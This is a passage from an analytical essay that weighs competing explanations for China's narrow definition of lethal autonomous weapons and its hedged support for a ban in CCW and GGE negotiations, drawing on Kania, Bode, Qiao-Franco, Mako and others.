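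As a party to the CCW, China could have blocked the final text but did not. The new mandate keeps the work in China's preferred forum and under the consensus rule, and it does not commit any party to a treaty. If the parties finish an instrument by 2028, they will have to decide whether to adopt it as a binding protocol, and China will have to say whether it considers the conditions mature.

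## Explanations for China's position

China has said what it would ban and when it might negotiate, but it has rarely explained why it chose these positions. The best-known explanation comes from Kania, who studies Chinese military strategy at the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank. She published it on 17 April 2018, four days after China called for a ban. She asked why China publicly backed a ban when the United States and Russia did not, even though the PLA was as interested in military AI as their armed forces were.

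### Strategic ambiguity

China's 2016 position paper backed a binding protocol, but its 2018 paper no longer did. Kania saw in this change "a degree of strategic ambiguity and apparent preference for optionality", meaning that China appeared to be avoiding firm commitments so that it could decide later.

She also cited the narrow definition as evidence. She thought a ban on so few weapons might be merely symbolic and could implicitly legitimise every autonomous weapon it left out. Once states have agreed that one kind of autonomous weapon is unlawful, a government can more easily present the other kinds as lawful. A narrow ban could therefore suit an army better than no ban.

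She also took the timing of the Chinese air force's drone swarm contest as a sign that a promise not to use such weapons was unlikely to stop China from building them. The PLA's 2011 dictionary defined an AI weapon broadly. She concluded only that there might be "daylight" between the diplomats and the military, and noted that the PLA's thinking had changed since the dictionary was published.

Neither fact is strong evidence of a deliberate plan. The PLA's dictionary entry was for AI weapons in general, and an army can define a class of weapons broadly while its diplomats negotiate a ban on one type. The contest shows only that China wanted the technology, which nobody disputes.

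Kania ends her argument by proposing a motive. The PLA has traditionally treated international law as a field of conflict, in a doctrine called *legal warfare*. Its aims include seizing "legal principle superiority" and using legal restrictions to delegitimise an opponent. If China backed a ban and the United States did not, China could condemn each new American autonomous weapon while its own weapons stayed outside the ban. Kania thought that such pressure might work better on democracies, where armed forces are more sensitive to public opinion.

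She made this argument cautiously, writing that China "might be strategically ambiguous" and that it was "worth considering" whether China wanted to pressure the United States and other democracies. Her caution was justified, because the doctrine shows how the PLA hopes to use law in general, but not whether the PLA had any role in the papers for Geneva.

The precedents Kania cites are also mixed. In 2017 China reportedly rejected the final report of a similar UN group on information security, which contributed to that process's collapse. At the time, China was condemning American "cyber hegemonism" while developing its own offensive cyber forces. But Kania also cites the political scientist Iain Johnston, who found that China since Mao has sometimes accepted arms control treaties that constrained it.

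The term "ambiguity" fits some parts of China's position better than others. The five characteristics are mostly narrow rather than vague, and *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2023) credits them with "conceptual clarity". China has been vaguer about whether a weapon with only some of the characteristics could be banned, and about when it would negotiate.

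On timing, the explanation has matched China's behavior well. If China wants to keep its options open, we would expect it to endorse a treaty in principle and attach conditions that it can interpret later. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs did this in October 2025 with the phrase "when the conditions are mature". The abstentions in 2023 and 2025 also fit. China's 2022 offer to regulate weapons outside the ban fits less well, though it committed China to little because each country would choose its own regulations.

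Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson's *China and the Ethics of Military AI* (2026) gives the explanation some independent support. They mapped China's internal debate on military AI, using official, military and academic sources, and found that Chinese actors use ambiguity strategically to balance international cooperation against national security. The study covers military AI as a whole, so it does not settle why China chose its particular wording on LAWS.

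### An army that wants control

Kania did not expect the PLA to send fully autonomous "killer robots" into battle. In 2018 she thought the technology too "nascent and brittle" for this to be an advantage. That judgement is now dated, but her political reasons have held up better. The PLA prizes centralised command and hesitates to give its own people much discretion, so it has even less reason to give discretion to machines. It is also the armed wing of the Communist Party, with a duty to keep the Party in power. An unpredictable weapon would be a far more serious embarrassment than the Chinese chatbot she mentions, which went offline after it answered "No" when asked whether it loved the Communist Party.

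Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson likewise list "the primacy of Party-led human control" among the principles of the Chinese debate.

This suggests a more charitable reading of the five characteristics. A commander who values control would fear a weapon that nobody can switch off and that develops in unexpected ways. China may have described weapons it does not want, in which case its support for a ban is sincere and requires it to give up little. A preference for control would also explain why China insists that people must be able to suspend an acceptable system at any time. According to Kania, the PLA seems less troubled than others by a human who only supervises a weapon, provided that the weapon remains controllable.

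But a wish for control cannot explain the whole definition. An army that wants control should be glad to ban any weapon it cannot recall, even if the weapon does not learn or kill indiscriminately. China would ban such a weapon only if it also had the other characteristics.

### What the delegates said in interviews

In interviews with Qiao-Franco and Bode, members of China's delegation to the GGE denied that China's definition of lethal autonomous weapons was narrow, saying they expected weapons without human oversight to arrive soon. On their account, China is trying to stop a dangerous weapon before a rival such as the United States builds it.

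The interviews are good evidence of how Chinese diplomats justify their country's position, and perhaps of what they believe, but weaker evidence of why the government adopted it. Delegates present a position that other officials help to decide, and they would be very unlikely to tell foreign academics that the definition was a loophole, even if it were one.

The delegates' answer also leaves much of the objection unanswered. They spoke of weapons without human oversight, but lack of oversight is only part of China's test. An American drone that hunted tanks without human supervision would be the kind of weapon the delegates said they expected. Yet China's ban would not cover it if it could tell a tank from a bus and ran on fixed software. If fear of American weapons were the main motive, China should have wanted a broader definition.

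Qiao-Franco and Bode themselves explain China's position differently. They call it "ambivalent" and trace it to competing practices in the economy, science and technology, defence, and diplomacy. A vague position can result without anyone planning it, because people who promote the AI industry have reason to resist rules that might hamper it, while diplomats may want China to look like a responsible power.

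If different parts of the government were pushing for different policies, some inconsistencies in China's position should favour the PLA and others should restrict it. If the ambiguity were planned, the inconsistencies should mostly favour the PLA. The record contains both kinds. In April 2018 China left the protocol out of a paper that warned against impeding AI, then called for a ban days later. In 2022 it proposed to prohibit unacceptable weapons themselves, apparently going beyond the ban on use it had called for earlier. These shifts do not prove that parts of the government disagreed, because a single ministry can also change its position, but they make a consistent plan less likely.

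### China, Russia and the United States compared

In their 2023 comparison of the three powers, Bode, Qiao-Franco and colleagues argue that China's main concern is geopolitical. After the United States quickly defeated Iraq in 1991 and later used drones across the Middle East, many Chinese analysts came to see it as the leader in military robotics and AI. A ban could restrain more advanced states, which China warned in 2021 might use autonomous weapons to "start a war or pursue hegemony".

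This explanation is close to what the delegates said. It differs from Kania's suggestion about pressure because a government that fears American weapons wants the United States to accept limits, while one that wants a propaganda advantage gains more if the United States refuses. Most of China's statements fit both motives, including its disarmament ambassador's 2021 call, reported by the South China Morning Post, for countries, "especially great powers", to show restraint in developing AI weapons.

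China's behaviour in the GGE is some evidence against fear as its main motive. Bode and colleagues attended the group's meetings and saw no clear urgency in the Chinese delegation about a binding instrument. A state that expects its rival to field uncontrollable weapons soon should want one quickly. The delegates may have seen little point in hurrying because Russia and the United States could block a treaty, but that would not explain why China abstained in New York, where no state had a veto.

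Meanwhile, China was developing similar weapons. The researchers mention three Chinese loitering munitions, the CM-501, CH-901 and WS-43, that can reportedly fly autonomously and find and identify targets. They also found no publicly accessible Chinese law against developing autonomous weapons.

China's position looks less unusual when compared with those of the United States and Russia. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not prohibit autonomous weapons, and in 2018 the United States described this standard as "a flexible term". Russia says it is committed to human control, but wants to leave the "specific forms and methods" of control to each state. It has also called autonomous weapons a matter for the future, while citing experience with existing systems as proof of the benefits of such weapons. Bode and colleagues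 conclude that all three powers are trying to keep room for their own weapons programmes.

China, Russia and the United States preserve their freedom of action in different ways. Russia and the United States have resisted new law, and favour a loose standard of human control in case they are held to it. China accepts the idea of new law but would apply its ban to very few weapons and has not said when it would negotiate. In 2022 it proposed letting each country choose its own measures for acceptable systems, which is close to Russia's view of human control.

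Smaller military powers have also been wary of commitments. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of a *Guardian* report, lists South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany among the countries that resisted a binding law at the Review Conference and preferred a non-binding agreement.

If so many governments hedge, we do not need a special Chinese doctrine of legal warfare to explain why China does. Any state investing in a new weapon without knowing how useful it will be has a reason to avoid early promises. But hedging does not explain why China publicly called for a ban, since Russia and the United States kept their freedom to develop such weapons without doing so. China's wish for American restraint, its wish to embarrass the United States, and the PLA's dislike of uncontrollable weapons could each explain the difference.

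### Mako's forecast

Gerald Mako, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge University, gave a simpler explanation in a piece for the Lieber Institute in March 2026. In his view, China requires all five characteristics in order to protect weapons that choose targets under human supervision, because it is developing many of them. China can advocate humanitarian principles and a binding treaty with little risk to these programmes. This explanation does not depend on China's position being ambiguous, because a clear but narrow ban would protect the weapons just as well.

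Mako describes China's standard as "meaningful human control", which is misleading, because China rejected that phrase and later wrote only of "human control". The difference supports his main point, since the looser phrase makes it easier to count supervision as control. He also identifies a drawback. Commanders must answer for unlawful attacks, but it is harder to establish who is responsible when a weapon makes many of the decisions and a person is only loosely involved.

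If this explanation is right, China will defend the all-five test and be flexible about almost everything else. Mako also made a forecast that could be checked against the outcome of the Review Conference. He saw no reason to expect a marked change soon. He thought Chinese delegates would "almost certainly" repeat that conditions must mature first, and that the most likely result was "incremental tweaks" to the GGE's draft, with modest concessions on wording about human judgement.

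He was largely right. China's concession in September was on human judgement and control, the subject he had named, and the November mandate did not commit China to a treaty. But the GGE achieved more than tweaks, since it agreed on a whole set of elements.

One report suggests that China's position may have shifted. According to Bot Mutiny, the *Guardian* counted China and Iran among the states that "expressed support or willingness for a new protocol" at the conference. If China expressed such support without asking for mature conditions first, it went further than it had in October 2025. But "support or willingness" could mean anything from leading the campaign to not blocking it. The same sentence also includes European and NATO states, several of which appear elsewhere in the summary as opponents of binding law. China had supported a protocol as early as 2016, so even unconditional support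 would have been a return to an earlier position.

We cannot infer much about China's motives from the forecast, because most of the other explanations would also have led us to expect little change. According to Løvold, Russia and the United States weakened the text in November, so China did not have to choose at the conference between a treaty and its weapons programmes.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

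A proposal to ban all autonomous weapons that cannot be recalled would help test these explanations. China should accept if it mainly wants to keep control of its weapons, because it would give up only weapons it does not want. It should also accept if it mainly fears American weapons without oversight, because the ban would cover many more of them. If it wants to keep its options open, it would probably avoid a clear answer. Mako's explanation suggests that China could accept the ban if its own weapons all had a recall command, but would resist a wider ban on weapons that attack under loose supervision.

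If the United States offered to limit its autonomous weapons on condition that China did the same, China's response would help show whether its position stems from fear or is propaganda. If China wants American restraint, it should be ready to bargain, even over weapons outside its five characteristics, but if it wants only to embarrass the United States, it would have reason to add new conditions. Such an offer is no longer far-fetched. According to Bot Mutiny, the United States said that President Xi Jinping and President Trump had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons during the week of the Review Conference.

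Chinese military documents would help most in explaining the PLA's own role. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design III* points out that China does not publish detailed procedures for its weapons reviews. If those procedures required a way to stop every autonomous weapon, they would support the view that the PLA cares about control. If they allowed weapons that China's diplomats call unacceptable, they would greatly strengthen Kania's suspicion of a gap between diplomacy and military practice. Drafts of the Geneva papers with comments from the ministries and the PLA could show whether the ambiguity was planned or came from a compromise between them.
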